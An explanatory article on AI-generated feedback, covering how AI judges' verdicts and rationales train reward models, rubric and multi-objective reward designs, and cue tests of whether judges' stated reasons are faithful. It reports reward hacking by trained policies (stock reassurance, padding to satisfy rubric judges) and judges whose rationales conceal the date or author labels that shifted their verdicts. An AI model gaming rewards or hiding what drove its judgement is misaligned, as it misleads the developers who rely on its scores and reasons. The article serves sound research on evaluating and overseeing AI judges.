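# Explaining AI-generated feedback: can an AI judge's reasons be trusted enough to correct a model?

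## What AI feedback is and what explaining it means

AI feedback consists of the scores, comparisons or critiques that one model produces about another model's outputs, which developers use to train or evaluate the second model. It grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind the first generation of chat assistants, in which people read pairs of responses and mark the better one. In AI feedback, a model evaluates the responses instead. Any model that scores or compares outputs is an AI judge, and its score or choice is its verdict. Many judges can also write a rationale, which gives reasons for the verdict, and some apply a rubric, a written list of criteria. It matters whether developers can rely on these reasons, because a model trained on a judge's feedback can learn the judge's mistakes.

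### From a verdict to a trained model

In an invented example, a user asks at what temperature water boils at sea level and why the figure drops in the mountains. Response A says in two sentences that water boils at 100 °C at sea level, and that it boils at a lower temperature higher up because the air pressure is lower. Response B gives the same answer in about 150 words. It calls the question fascinating, explains air pressure at length, adds that pasta takes longer to cook at altitude, and offers further help. It also gives the boiling point in Denver, at about 1,600 metres, as 90 °C, when the true figure is close to 95 °C. An AI judge picks B despite the padding and the small error, and its stated reason is that B is "more thorough".

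*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLHF as three steps: collecting preferences, training a reward model on them, and optimising the policy (the model in training) without letting it drift too far from where it began. AI feedback changes the first step. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes this change statistically: an AI judge's probability of preferring one response to another replaces a human's, so any bias in the judge can distort the objective of the whole process.

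The verdict turns the two responses into a preference pair consisting of a prompt x, a winner y+ and a loser y−. Here y+ is the padded answer. The standard preference pair doesn't include the rationale, so "more thorough" is dropped.

A reward model then learns from many such pairs to give any single response a number. Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, built theirs in a common way, by replacing the last layer of a language model with one that outputs a single score. The usual training loss comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

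$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_+) - r(x, y_-)\big), \qquad \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}$$

The sigmoid function σ converts the winner's score minus the loser's score into a number between 0 and 1, the predicted probability that the labelled winner is preferred. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. It is close to zero when the reward model scores the winner far above the loser, and it grows as the winner's score falls relative to the loser's.

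Suppose the untrained reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4. The judge labeled B the winner, so the difference is 0.4 − 1.2 = −0.8. The sigmoid converts this to a probability of 0.31, and the loss is 1.17. Training adjusts the model's weights to raise B's score and lower A's. If the two scores swap, the difference becomes +0.8, the probability 0.69 and the loss 0.37. Only the difference affects the loss, so adding 10 to both scores would not change it. The lower loss counts as an improvement in training, even though the reward model originally ranked this pair correctly and has now learned the judge's mistake.

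One bad pair among many thousands does little harm, but bad pairs that resemble one another can mislead the reward model, because it fits whatever regularities predict the labels. Ye and colleagues, who worked with human labels, say that reward models quickly overfit superficial features, and they stopped after one pass through their 5,000 conversations because longer training made the overfitting worse. They also cite earlier work on a bias towards longer responses, and note that it is hard to tell whether a reward model has learned what people prefer or only a surface feature that correlates with it. AI labels enter the same loss, so they carry the same risk, though its size depends on the judge.

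In the last part of the loop, the policy writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The objective is to find the policy π that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of a fixed reference model, and β sets the penalty's weight. The original judge does not have to read any of these new responses. The reward model scores them by extrapolating from the judge's old verdicts, and if enough of those resembled the one about boiling water, padded responses get higher rewards.

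Not every system has all three parts. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) puts a language model's judgement directly into the objective, without fitting a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation, which *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) recounts in its history of the field, trains the policy on the preference pairs themselves. A language model that supplies the reward directly can also supply a rationale, whereas a fitted reward model of the kind Ye and colleagues used as their baseline outputs only a number. The rationales behind that reward model's training labels are explanations of a different model.

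### Where AI feedback came from

Anthropic researchers introduced the method to language-model training in December 2022. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train a harmless assistant using a short list of written principles instead of human labels for harm. They first had a model critique and rewrite its own responses. In one example, a user asked for help hacking a neighbour's wifi, and the model complied. The researchers then asked it to identify what was harmful in its response, and it wrote that the hack would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. Next, they had it rewrite the response accordingly. They ran four such rounds per prompt, each with a principle drawn at random from a set of 16, and fine-tuned a model on the rewritten responses.

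Preference labels came next. The fine-tuned model wrote two responses to a harmful prompt, and a second model received them as options (A) and (B), together with a principle such as choosing what a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say. Bai and colleagues used the probabilities the second model gave the two options as the label. They collected 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness this way and mixed them with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, so even the founding experiment relied partly on human labels. Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant less harmful than assistants trained on human labels. The comparison somewhat favoured the new method because the crowdworkers had instructions to mark down evasive answers, which the older human data had probably rewarded.

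Bai and colleagues also let the judging model reason in writing before it chose. This changed the training signal, because after arguing for one option, the model gave it a probability near 100 per cent. They limited these probabilities to between 40 and 60 per cent, because otherwise the policy learned to give more extreme responses. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model needs a score gap of about 4.6 between the two responses to match a label of 99 per cent, but only about 0.4 to match a label of 60 per cent.

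Policies trained too long against the reward model could add stock reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to their answers to most hostile prompts. This is an early case of reward hacking, in which a policy raises the judge's score without improving the quality the score is meant to measure.

The paper introduced the terms reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) and Constitutional AI, and readers confused them. RLAIF is the general method and Constitutional AI is one application of it, according to *Beyond human data*, an early Interconnects newsletter post. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* reports that a 2023 comparison by Lee and colleagues found RLAIF about as good as RLHF at aligning models.

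AI feedback is routine by 2026. In *Lecture 7* of his course on RLHF, Lambert says it became the default after some early debate, and he gives cost as one obvious reason. He estimates that a human preference label costs one to ten dollars or more, and a model's less than a cent. This is an informed practitioner's view, and nobody has published a count of what the laboratories do. Lambert adds that leading developers still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and that no study has mapped the right balance of human and AI data across all domains. He also describes a newer use by Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, which trained its Composer 2.5 model with a judge that checked the model's attempts against a list of common bugs and inserted a hint where it found one. The model then learned to produce, without the hint, what it would have produced with it.

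Lambert repeats a rule of thumb from those early debates that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise but a lot of bias. If that is roughly right, explanations should be more useful for AI feedback than for human feedback. Random errors have no common cause to find, but someone who can identify a systematic bias has a chance of removing it.

### Four properties of an explanation

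Bai and colleagues hoped that written principles and written reasoning would be easier to inspect than tens of thousands of human labels. They also acknowledged that handing supervision to models meant automating decisions and "quite possibly obscuring" them. Both can be true because a readable explanation of a verdict can succeed or fail in four separate ways. It is *plausible* if a reader finds it convincing, and *faithful* if it identifies what actually produced the verdict. It is *correct about the response* if its claims about the response are true, and *useful for a correction* if acting on it leads to a better judge, better data or a better policy.

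The rationale "more thorough" is plausible because B covers more than A does. But suppose someone deletes the compliment at the start of B and the offer of help at the end, leaves every fact in place, and the judge now picks A. Then those two friendly phrases produced the original verdict, and the rationale is unfaithful even though it is still plausible.

Or suppose the judge writes that it chose B because B gives the right boiling point of water in Denver, while A gives none. B's figure is 90 °C, and changing it to 60 °C makes B lose, so the figure did decide the verdict. The explanation is faithful because it names the real cause of the verdict, but it is also wrong, because 90 °C is not the right boiling point. Testing the explanation only against the judge's behaviour would miss this error, which a reference table would reveal.

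An accurate remark can also be useless. The remark that B mentions Denver and A does not is true, and that difference might even have decided the verdict. But a developer who responded by removing city names from the training data would still have a judge that accepts wrong temperatures.

An improvement that follows an explanation is weak evidence that the explanation helped, unless someone has also tried the same correction without it. *Constitutional AI* reports, from a reading of samples, that a 52-billion-parameter model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet its revisions were generally less harmful than the original responses. But asking large models for a revision without a critique made no noticeable difference to the harmlessness scores, so the instruction to remove harmful content may explain most of the improvement. Critiques did raise the scores of small models,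 but the remark about inaccuracy concerns the large one. An incorrect explanation may sometimes help, but this experiment does not establish that one did.

### One verdict or a general tendency

The discussion so far has been about explaining a single verdict. Developers often want to know more broadly what a judge tends to reward across thousands of pairs, and answering one question does not answer the other. A judge that does not favor longer responses overall might still pick B because of the remark about pasta. Another judge might choose the longer response in 70 pairs out of 100 but pick B for its tone. Even the 70 choices would be ambiguous, since longer responses often also contain more information.

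Whether a single judgment or a recurring tendency matters more depends on how the feedback is used in training. In a dataset like that of Bai and colleagues, one odd label among 182,831 barely changes the reward model, but the policy can exploit a tendency that recurs throughout the labels. In a set-up like Composer 2.5's, the individual critique matters more, because a hint about one bug in one attempt becomes its own training target.

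A developer must also decide whether to correct the judge, the data or the policy. For the boiling-water pair, the developer could change the judge's instructions so that it checks figures before it compares answers. Bai and colleagues made this kind of correction when they reworded their principles to discourage overreactive and accusatory responses. The change seemed to them to improve behaviour, though they report no measurement. The developer could instead repair the data, by reversing the label or adding pairs in which the short correct answer wins, or train the policy directly to stop padding. None of these corrections replaces the others, because improving the judge does not change the labels it has already produced, and a policy that has learned to pad will keep padding after the data is cleaned until it is trained again.

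To choose among them, the developer needs a more specific explanation than "more thorough". The judge may have preferred B for its length alone, for its tone (the compliment and the offer of help), or for its content, which includes a true remark about pasta and a false one about Denver. It may have failed to detect the error, or detected it and given it little weight, and those two faults call for different repairs. The developer also needs to know whether the judge would make the same choice about train timetables or tax forms, and whether a reward model fitted to its verdicts has learned the same preference or a cruder version of it.

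## Getting the judge to state its reasons

Developers can get reasons from a judge in several formats, which differ in how tightly the reasons are tied to the score. In the loosest, the judge gives a verdict and then writes a paragraph about it, while in the tightest, the score is a sum of named terms. Tighter formats give a reader more to check, but every format leaves part of the judgement unexplained.

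### A reason written after the verdict

The simplest prompt asks the judge to choose between two responses and then explain the choice. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends only on the text before it. If the judge writes "B" and then explains that B is more thorough, the explanation cannot have influenced the choice. A developer could stop the model right after the letter without changing any label in the dataset. The explanation may still be accurate, because the same internal processing could produce both the choice and a true account of the reasons for it.

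This format adds little computation because the developer needs explanations only for the verdicts that someone will read. A reader can compare the explanation with the two responses and catch false statements about them. But the explanation doesn't show how the judge arrived at "B", and a bad reason is easy to miss because it doesn't affect the score.

The order of the text can also mislead readers. Many recent models reason at length before they answer, so an explanation printed after the verdict may summarise that reasoning, or leave out the part that mattered to the verdict.

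### A critique written before the score

If the critique comes first, the score can depend on it. Ye and colleagues tested this with their human-labelled conversations. A critic model read one response at a time, without seeing the rival response or the human label, and wrote a short paragraph on how helpful and correct it was. The researchers attached each critique c to its response and trained the reward model on the combined text. Leaving aside a small term for how strongly the annotator preferred the winner, the loss is the familiar one with the critiques added:

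$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_+, c_+) - r(x, y_-, c_-)\big)$$

The same critic then has to write a critique for every new response that the reward model scores.

The results depended heavily on the critic and on the starting model. The main test was RewardBench, which has a better and a worse response to each prompt. Accuracy is the share of pairs that the judge ranks correctly. A reward model built on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 0.55 on the reasoning questions without critiques and 0.75 with critiques from GPT-4 Turbo. With critiques from a small chat model, its reasoning score fell from 0.55 to 0.43, although its accuracy on ordinary chat rose from 0.20 to 0.57. Command R, which had already been trained on a lot of preference data, scored 0.90 on reasoning without critiques and lower with critiques from any of the six critics.

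Ye and colleagues estimate that one high-quality critique is worth about 40 plain preference pairs, because 5,000 pairs with GPT-4 Turbo critiques beat 200,000 pairs without critiques. That estimate is shaky because it relies on an average over four categories. On ordinary chat, the 35-billion-parameter reward model trained on those 5,000 pairs with critiques scored only 0.38, which is worse than guessing. When the critiques came from Command R+, a weaker critic, the advantage had mostly disappeared by 200,000 pairs.

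The best critic in that experiment was a stronger model from another company, and a developer working on a frontier model may have no stronger model to borrow. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, used the same model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, as the critic and as the basis of the reward model. Their method, Critic-RM, works as follows:

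1. The model writes ten critiques of each response in a preference pair and gives each critique's response a score from 1 to 10.
2. The developers average the scores and keep the pair only if the labelled winner has the higher average.
3. The model refines the surviving critiques, either by summarising them or by grading them so that the developers can keep the top two.
4. The model trains on the data twice. The first pass teaches it only to write critiques, and the second gradually shifts to predicting a reward from the response and critique together.

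The training loss is λ times the critique loss plus (1 − λ) times the reward loss. The weight λ stays at 1 for the first pass and falls from 1 to 0.1 during the second. This schedule trains the model to write critiques for longer while limiting how many passes through the data the reward part gets, because it overfits quickly.

Most of the labels came from people. The rest came from synthetic data, such as maths problems in which a solution with the right answer is preferred to one with a wrong answer. On RewardBench, the plain reward model scored 86.4 and the two versions of Critic-RM scored 89.6 and 90.5, which the paper reports as relative gains of 3.7 to 4.7 per cent. Over half of the improvement came from safety prompts, where accuracy rose from 83.8 to about 94, while accuracy on ordinary chat fell slightly. Yu and colleagues also report that Critic-RM needed only 10 per cent of the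 labelled data to beat the plain model. Averaging the reward over 32 critiques per response, instead of one, added another 0.5 to 0.9 points. Yu and colleagues list slower scoring and testing on only one base model as limitations.

When an annotator's label is wrong, the filter in step 2 trains the model to write good-sounding reasons for the wrong choice. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use the critiques as explanations. Suppose an annotator preferred B, the padded answer about boiling water. If the model praises B as thorough and scores it high, the developers keep the pair, but if it points out the wrong figure for Denver and scores B lower, they throw the pair away. The filter does remove many bad critiques, and accuracy dropped without it.

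Critic-RM writes a critique before it scores a response, which gives readers more information than a score alone. They still can't see how the model turns text into a score. The scoring component takes both the response and the critique as input, so it can reward length even if the critique never mentions length. A harsh critique followed by a high score is one visible sign of failure.

### A rubric scored item by item

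The items in a rubric are usually yes-or-no questions. Developers were already using rubrics for evaluation when several groups began to train models on them directly in 2025. Rubrics appealed to these groups because they can provide a reward for open-ended questions, where no program can check the final answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a 2026 survey, also cites rubrics in mathematics that penalise spurious reasoning steps behind a correct answer.

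Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write a separate rubric for each of about 40,000 medical and science questions, using a reference answer as a guide. A rubric had 7.5 items on average. An AI judge marks each item as satisfied (c = 1) or not (c = 0), and the reward is the weighted share of satisfied items:

$$r(x, y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x, y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

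The researchers set the weights by hand: 1.0 for an essential item, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. An invented rubric for the boiling-water question, with those weights, gives these marks:

| Item | Weight | A | B, if the judge misses the Denver error | B, if the judge catches it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States that water boils at 100 °C at sea level | 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
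| Explains the role of lower air pressure | 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Avoids false figures | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Names a place at high altitude | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Mentions a practical effect, such as cooking time | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Reward** | | **0.83** | **1.00** | **0.74** |

This is much more useful than "more thorough", because the verdict depends on one mark in the third row, which a reader can check against a reference table. The reader can also see a fault in the rubric, which has no item that counts against the compliment or the padding. Without the third item, B would win by 1.00 to 0.77 even with a perfect judge.

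Readers can also catch mistakes in the rubric. One science question in the dataset is about how "immulcifiers" affect solubility, apparently a garbling of "emulsifiers". The rubric gives four points for explaining how immulcifiers work, so a policy would earn credit for describing a substance that does not exist. A chemist reading the rubric would notice this error immediately, but could not find it in the weights of an ordinary reward model.

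The numbers in the weight column are easy to read but hard to justify. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the importance labels, the trained policy scored 38.8 per cent on HealthBench, a benchmark of clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, compared with 37.2 per cent with the labels. They regard the difference as minimal, so the weights may explain little about why the training worked.

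They also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10. This produced the best policies overall, with relative gains of up to 31 per cent on HealthBench over training with a judge that had no rubric. But the score comes without an item-by-item account, because the judge combines the criteria internally. The same model, GPT-4o-mini, supplied the training rewards and graded the HealthBench answers, so some of the gain may come from policies learning to satisfy that judge. An improvement of up to 7 per cent on multiple-choice science questions, which have fixed answers, suggests that some of the gain was real.

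Scoring each item separately takes more calls to the judge than asking for a single verdict. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 responses per question during training, so checking 7.5 items per response separately takes about 120 judgements per question. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses one call to mark every item. This may make the marks less independent, since a good overall impression of the response can affect them all.

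*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared cheaper judges with a panel of three frontier models. Measured against the panel, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10 per cent of items on medical questions and 20 per cent on science questions. As a policy trained against GPT-4o-mini, the share of its newly credited items that all three panel members rejected rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15 and 28 per cent and did not rise. The panel can be wrong too, though it agreed with human graders about as well as they agreed with one another.

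The judges typically went wrong by giving full credit when a response met half of a two-part requirement, implied something without stating it, or was on the right topic but made a different claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes another error, which it calls vacuous credit, where a judge gives high marks for empty assurances or generic safety advice when the required content is missing altogether. In each case the reader sees a tick beside an item and has to read the response to discover that the tick is wrong. Judges can explain every tick, as those of Mahmoud and colleagues did, but the explanation is again free text, with the same uncertainty about what produced it.

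Marking every item correctly does not fix a bad rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues found that even with the stronger training judge, evaluators who used the rubric preferred the trained policy, while evaluators without it preferred the original model. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that the first group preferred the trained policy on 85.8 per cent of prompts and the second preferred the original model on 78.4 per cent. The survey attributes this to the 90.2 per cent of rubric weight that rewarded the presence of some statement. A policy can satisfy such items by writing longer answers with more claims, much like B, and Mahmoud and colleagues saw factual correctness and conciseness fall. Their evidence for the link is correlational, but the table above shows the mechanism.

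In ordinary training, several faults of this kind occur together and are hard to separate. Wang, Hao and colleagues therefore planted known biases in a rubric judge, which let them see when a policy began to exploit each one (*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

### A reward split into named dimensions

A rubric judge still doesn't explain how it decides whether a response satisfies each item. A reward model can instead output several named scores and add them up. The best-known model of this kind is ArmoRM, which Wang, Xiong and colleagues built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and described in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024).

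One layer of ArmoRM predicts 19 ratings for a response, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. This layer was trained on eight datasets of single responses rated on a scale. A second, small network called the gate takes only the prompt as input and assigns each rating a weight. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. The gate can give more weight to safety when a prompt invites dangerous answers, and more to correctness when it is a maths question. The gate was trained on preference pairs with the usual Bradley-Terry loss.

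Most of the 19 ratings turned out to rise with verbosity, so the researchers subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each. The final reward is

$$R(x, y) = \sum_i g_i(x)\,\big(r_i(x, y) - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbose}}(x, y)\big)$$

where r_i is the rating on dimension i, g_i is its weight, and λ_i sets the size of the verbosity penalty.

In a two-dimensional version of the boiling-water pair with invented numbers, the gate gives helpfulness a weight of 0.6 and correctness 0.4. Response A scores 0.60 for helpfulness, 0.80 for correctness and 0.20 for verbosity, and B scores 0.80, 0.70 and 0.90. With no penalty, A gets 0.6 × 0.60 + 0.4 × 0.80 = 0.68 and B gets 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.70 = 0.76. B's lead of 0.08 splits exactly into a gain of 0.12 from helpfulness and a loss of 0.04 from correctness.

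Now let λ be 0.4 for helpfulness and 0.1 for correctness. A's adjusted scores are 0.52 and 0.78, and B's are 0.44 and 0.61. The totals become 0.62 for A and 0.51 for B, so A, the short answer, wins.

This format links the explanation to the score more tightly than the others do, because the model computes the reward by adding these terms, so nobody has to trust a written account of the sum. What the terms measure is less certain. The layer learned to predict "helpfulness" ratings given by people or models, and if those raters liked long answers, B's 0.80 may partly reflect length. The penalty corrects for this only on average. The researchers chose each λ so that the adjusted rating has no correlation with verbosity across a reference dataset, which does not guarantee a fair result for any particular pair. An answer that needs to be long could lose points it deserves.

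The weights raise a similar problem. A reader can see that helpfulness counted for 0.6 but not why, because the gate that set this weight is a neural network with three hidden layers and outputs no explanation. A failure would appear as a strange weight, such as a high one for safety on a question about boiling water, or as a dimension score that contradicts the text. A correctness score of 0.70 for B should prompt someone to look for the error, but it does not show where the error is.

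ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, against 83.6 for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model of the same size and family. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from splitting the reward, because ArmoRM also learned from many detailed ratings that preference pairs don't contain. Those ratings are the main expense. Scoring takes little compute because the model writes no text.

In some designs, only part of the reward can be traced to named features. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, added response length, toxicity and two other measured features to reward models trained on human labels, and accuracy improved. But their formula also has a large term for the text as a whole and terms for how the text interacts with the named features, so the length coefficient alone cannot show how much length mattered.

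### Whether asking for reasons improves the verdict

Ye and colleagues also tried Command R+ as a judge without a reward model. It ranked 7 per cent of the reasoning pairs correctly when it gave only a score from 0 to 10, and 37 per cent when it wrote a critique first. Both figures are far below chance, probably because the judge often gave the two responses the same score and ties counted as errors. The critique may have helped partly by breaking ties.

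A developer can also break ties by averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each when it is about to write a score, instead of taking the most likely one. If the judge gives two responses each a 60 per cent chance of a 7, but gives the first a 40 per cent chance of an 8 and the second a 40 per cent chance of a 6, the most likely score is 7 for both, but the averages are 7.4 and 6.6.

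Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that asking for a brief explanation first tends to make this method less accurate. Judges using averages were more accurate without the explanation in 30 of 40 scoring comparisons. Llama-3.1-8B scored 79.3 per cent on RewardBench without an explanation and 72.7 per cent with one. Writing the explanation first makes the judge's probabilities bunch around a single score. Anthropic's researchers had earlier reported the same effect in *Constitutional AI*.

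But when judges had to pick the better of two responses instead of scoring them, the smaller judges generally needed the explanation. Without it, Prometheus-2-7B, a model trained for evaluation, fell from 75.4 to 33.4 per cent on one benchmark, whereas GPT-4o did slightly better on RewardBench.

Later work is more favourable to reasoning, perhaps because newer models are trained to reason at length rather than just write a brief explanation on request. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that the same judges did better on RewardBench with their reasoning mode on than with it off. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured whether a judge's individual scores agreed with its head-to-head choices. Removing the explanation generally made judges less consistent on easy pairs. On hard pairs, it made weaker judges much less consistent, but a few of the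 strongest stayed stable or improved slightly.

Whether the judge reasons can also affect the policy trained with it. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies trained with judges that did not reason earned rising rewards from those judges, while a stronger judge began to give them lower scores. Reasoning judges that thought for longer produced better policies, according to the same stronger judge.

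### Why a more accurate judge may still give the wrong reasons

An increase in accuracy shows that writing the text helped, but not that the reasons in the text decided the verdict. A reward model could learn only to detect whether a critique sounds negative. If critiques of bad responses tend to sound negative, the model will rank the responses correctly even when the listed faults are invented. Ye and colleagues found that weak critiques lowered accuracy. This shows that the text affects the score, but it doesn't show whether the specific criticisms matter or only the general tone.

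Two judges can also give different reasons for equally accurate verdicts. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) split human explanations of preferences into separate points. They asked 19 models to list their reasons before choosing, and used another model to count how many of the human points each list contained. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini were about equally accurate, but o3-mini matched almost 50 per cent fewer of the human points. Even the best models matched only about 40 per cent of them.

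In one case, a user asked for advertisements for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. Both o3 and o3-mini correctly chose response B. Like the human expert, o3 noted that A broke the limit and left out the game's name. Instead, o3-mini praised B's emojis and its heading, which claimed that the advertisements were under 100 characters, without checking A's length. Its reasons matched none of the expert's four points. The researchers also found that training a judge on verdicts alone made its reasons less like the human ones.

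They call a correct verdict with poor reasons "deceptive alignment", a term other researchers usually reserve for a model that hides its aims. They measured agreement with people, and *R-Align* (2026) uses a similar check, asking a model whether a judge's rationale captures the decisive points in an expert's. Neither comparison shows that a judge's reasons are faithful. o3-mini may have chosen B for its emojis, which would make its shallow explanation faithful, and o3 may have written a sensible list of faults that had little to do with its choice. To find out, someone would have to remove the emojis, or shorten A to fit the limit, and ask each model again.

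## Checking whether the stated reason drove the verdict

Editing a response to test a judge's rationale often changes several things at once. The cue test avoids this by keeping both responses fixed and changing only a cue, which is irrelevant information about them in the judge's prompt, such as labels with each response's author or date. If the verdict changes when only the labels change, the labels helped to cause it, and a faithful rationale should mention them.

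### How the test works

Suppose a developer adds two invented sentences to the boiling-water prompt, one dating response A to 2025 and the other dating response B to 1950. The judge picks A, and its stated reason is that A is "accurate and concise". The developer then swaps the two dates, keeps the responses in the same order, and runs the prompt again. The judge now picks B, and its stated reason is that B is "more thorough".

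Each rationale is plausible by itself, but A was just as concise in the second run and B was just as thorough in the first, so neither quality explains why the verdict changed. The swap also rules out a preference for whichever response comes first and the possibility that A is simply better, because both influences are the same in the two runs.

Over many pairs, researchers summarise the results with two figures. The *verdict shift rate* measures how far the verdicts move when the labels change places, and the *cue acknowledgment rate* is the share of rationales that mention the label. Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, define the first as the proportion of verdicts that flip, but the figures they report are a difference between two selection rates. For dates, it is

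$$\text{VSR} = P(\text{picks 1} \mid \text{1 new, 2 old}) - P(\text{picks 1} \mid \text{1 old, 2 new})$$

A positive value means that the "new" label attracts verdicts.

### A 30-point shift that no rationale mentioned

Marioriyad and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash as judges on 100 pairs from each of two datasets. ELI5 contains questions and long explanatory answers from a Reddit forum, and LitBench contains pairs of short stories. The judge had to return the number of the better response and then a brief reason. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token, to zero.

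On ELI5, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72 per cent of the time when that answer was labelled "new" and the other "old". Swapping the labels reduced this to 42 per cent, a drop of 30 points. None of the rationales mentioned the dates. They cited strengths such as clarity, fluency and completeness instead.

Authorship labels also changed the verdicts. GPT-4o chose the first ELI5 answer 62 per cent of the time when the labels attributed it to an expert and the other to an unknown source, and 44 per cent after the swap. With date labels, Gemini's verdicts shifted by 16 points on ELI5 and 4 on LitBench. They shifted by 22 points on LitBench when the labels attributed one story to a human and the other to a language model. The acknowledgment rate was zero in every condition.

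GPT-4o's 30-point difference is a net figure, since some verdicts may have flipped towards the new label while others flipped towards the old one. Per 100 pairs, selection rates of 72 and 42 per cent could result from as few as 30 flips, all towards the new label, or as many as 86, with 58 towards the new label and 28 towards the old. Where the actual number falls in that range can't be determined from the published rates.

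A date or an author is sometimes relevant. For a science question, a recent answer may be more likely to be right than one from 1950, and an expert may be more likely to be right than an unknown source. That might justify the shift, but not leaving the label out of the rationale. A judge that marked an answer down for its age and said so in its rationale would be faithful, whether or not the penalty was sensible.

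Marioriyad and colleagues expect a faithful judge to have a low shift rate and a high acknowledgment rate. But a judge that ignores the label need not mention it, so an acknowledgment rate of zero is a bad sign only when the label changes the verdicts.

### Judges that did mention the label

A larger study, *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), found that some judges often mentioned the label. It tested six judges with labels for source, date, and the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education, again using 100 pairs per dataset and a temperature of zero. The table shows five of the judges' results for the date labels.

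| Judge | ELI5 shift (points) | ELI5 rationales mentioning the date | LitBench shift (points) | LitBench rationales mentioning the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0% | 16 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 0% | 9 | 1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 | 0% | 14 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 46% | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32 | 57% | 29 | 5% |

On ELI5, Gemma's and Qwen's explanations often mentioned the dates, but the dates still shifted their verdicts by 37 and 32 points. On the LitBench stories, their explanations almost never mentioned the dates, yet their verdicts shifted nearly as much. The sixth judge, Claude 3 Haiku, had its verdicts shift by 71 points on LitBench, and its explanations never mentioned the dates.

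Conversely, Gemma mentioned the authors' ethnicity in 25 per cent of its ELI5 rationales and Qwen in 46 per cent, although their verdicts shifted by 0 and −3 points. Someone who read only the rationales would conclude that ethnicity affected these judges' verdicts and that dates did not affect GPT-4o's. The shift rates suggest the reverse in both cases, though a net shift of zero could again hide flips that cancel.

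Gender labels produced small shifts of at most six points, in both directions, and the judge never mentioned the labels, as we would expect from a judge that ignores gender.

The acknowledgment rate also doesn't measure how often a model mentions the label when the label changes its verdict. Marioriyad and colleagues count any explicit reference to the label and average over all the rationales, including those for pairs whose verdict never changed. For Gemma on ELI5, 46 per cent of 200 rationales is 92. Suppose the verdict changed for exactly 37 pairs, the minimum that a 37-point shift allows. The 92 rationales that mention the date could include all 74 from those pairs, or they could all be among the 126 from the other 63 pairs. The rate is therefore consistent with Gemma disclosing the date for every changed verdict or for none of them.

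A developer can settle this by calculating the acknowledgment rate only for pairs whose verdict flipped. GPT-4o's result is clearer because its rate was zero across all the rationales, so it is also zero for the flipped pairs.

### Whether the prompt explains the omission

The prompt in *The Silent Judge* asked for the choice first and then for "a brief explanation of why this response is better". This wording invites a comment on the response's merits, and a brief explanation may omit a minor influence. A judge that wrote about clarity was arguably answering the question. The prompt can't fully explain why a judge left out the labels, because Gemma and Qwen often mentioned them under a similar prompt. But a fairer test would ask for everything that affected the choice, both before and after the verdict.

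Research outside judging suggests that writing the reasoning first does not fix the problem. Marioriyad and colleagues recount that in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues steered models towards particular answers, and the models' step-by-step reasoning justified those answers without revealing what had steered them. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues tested models trained to reason at length. They hid the correct answer in the prompt as a hint, and the models often followed the hint but rarely acknowledged it. These models were answering questions, not comparing pairs of responses, so their disclosure rates may not carry over to judges.

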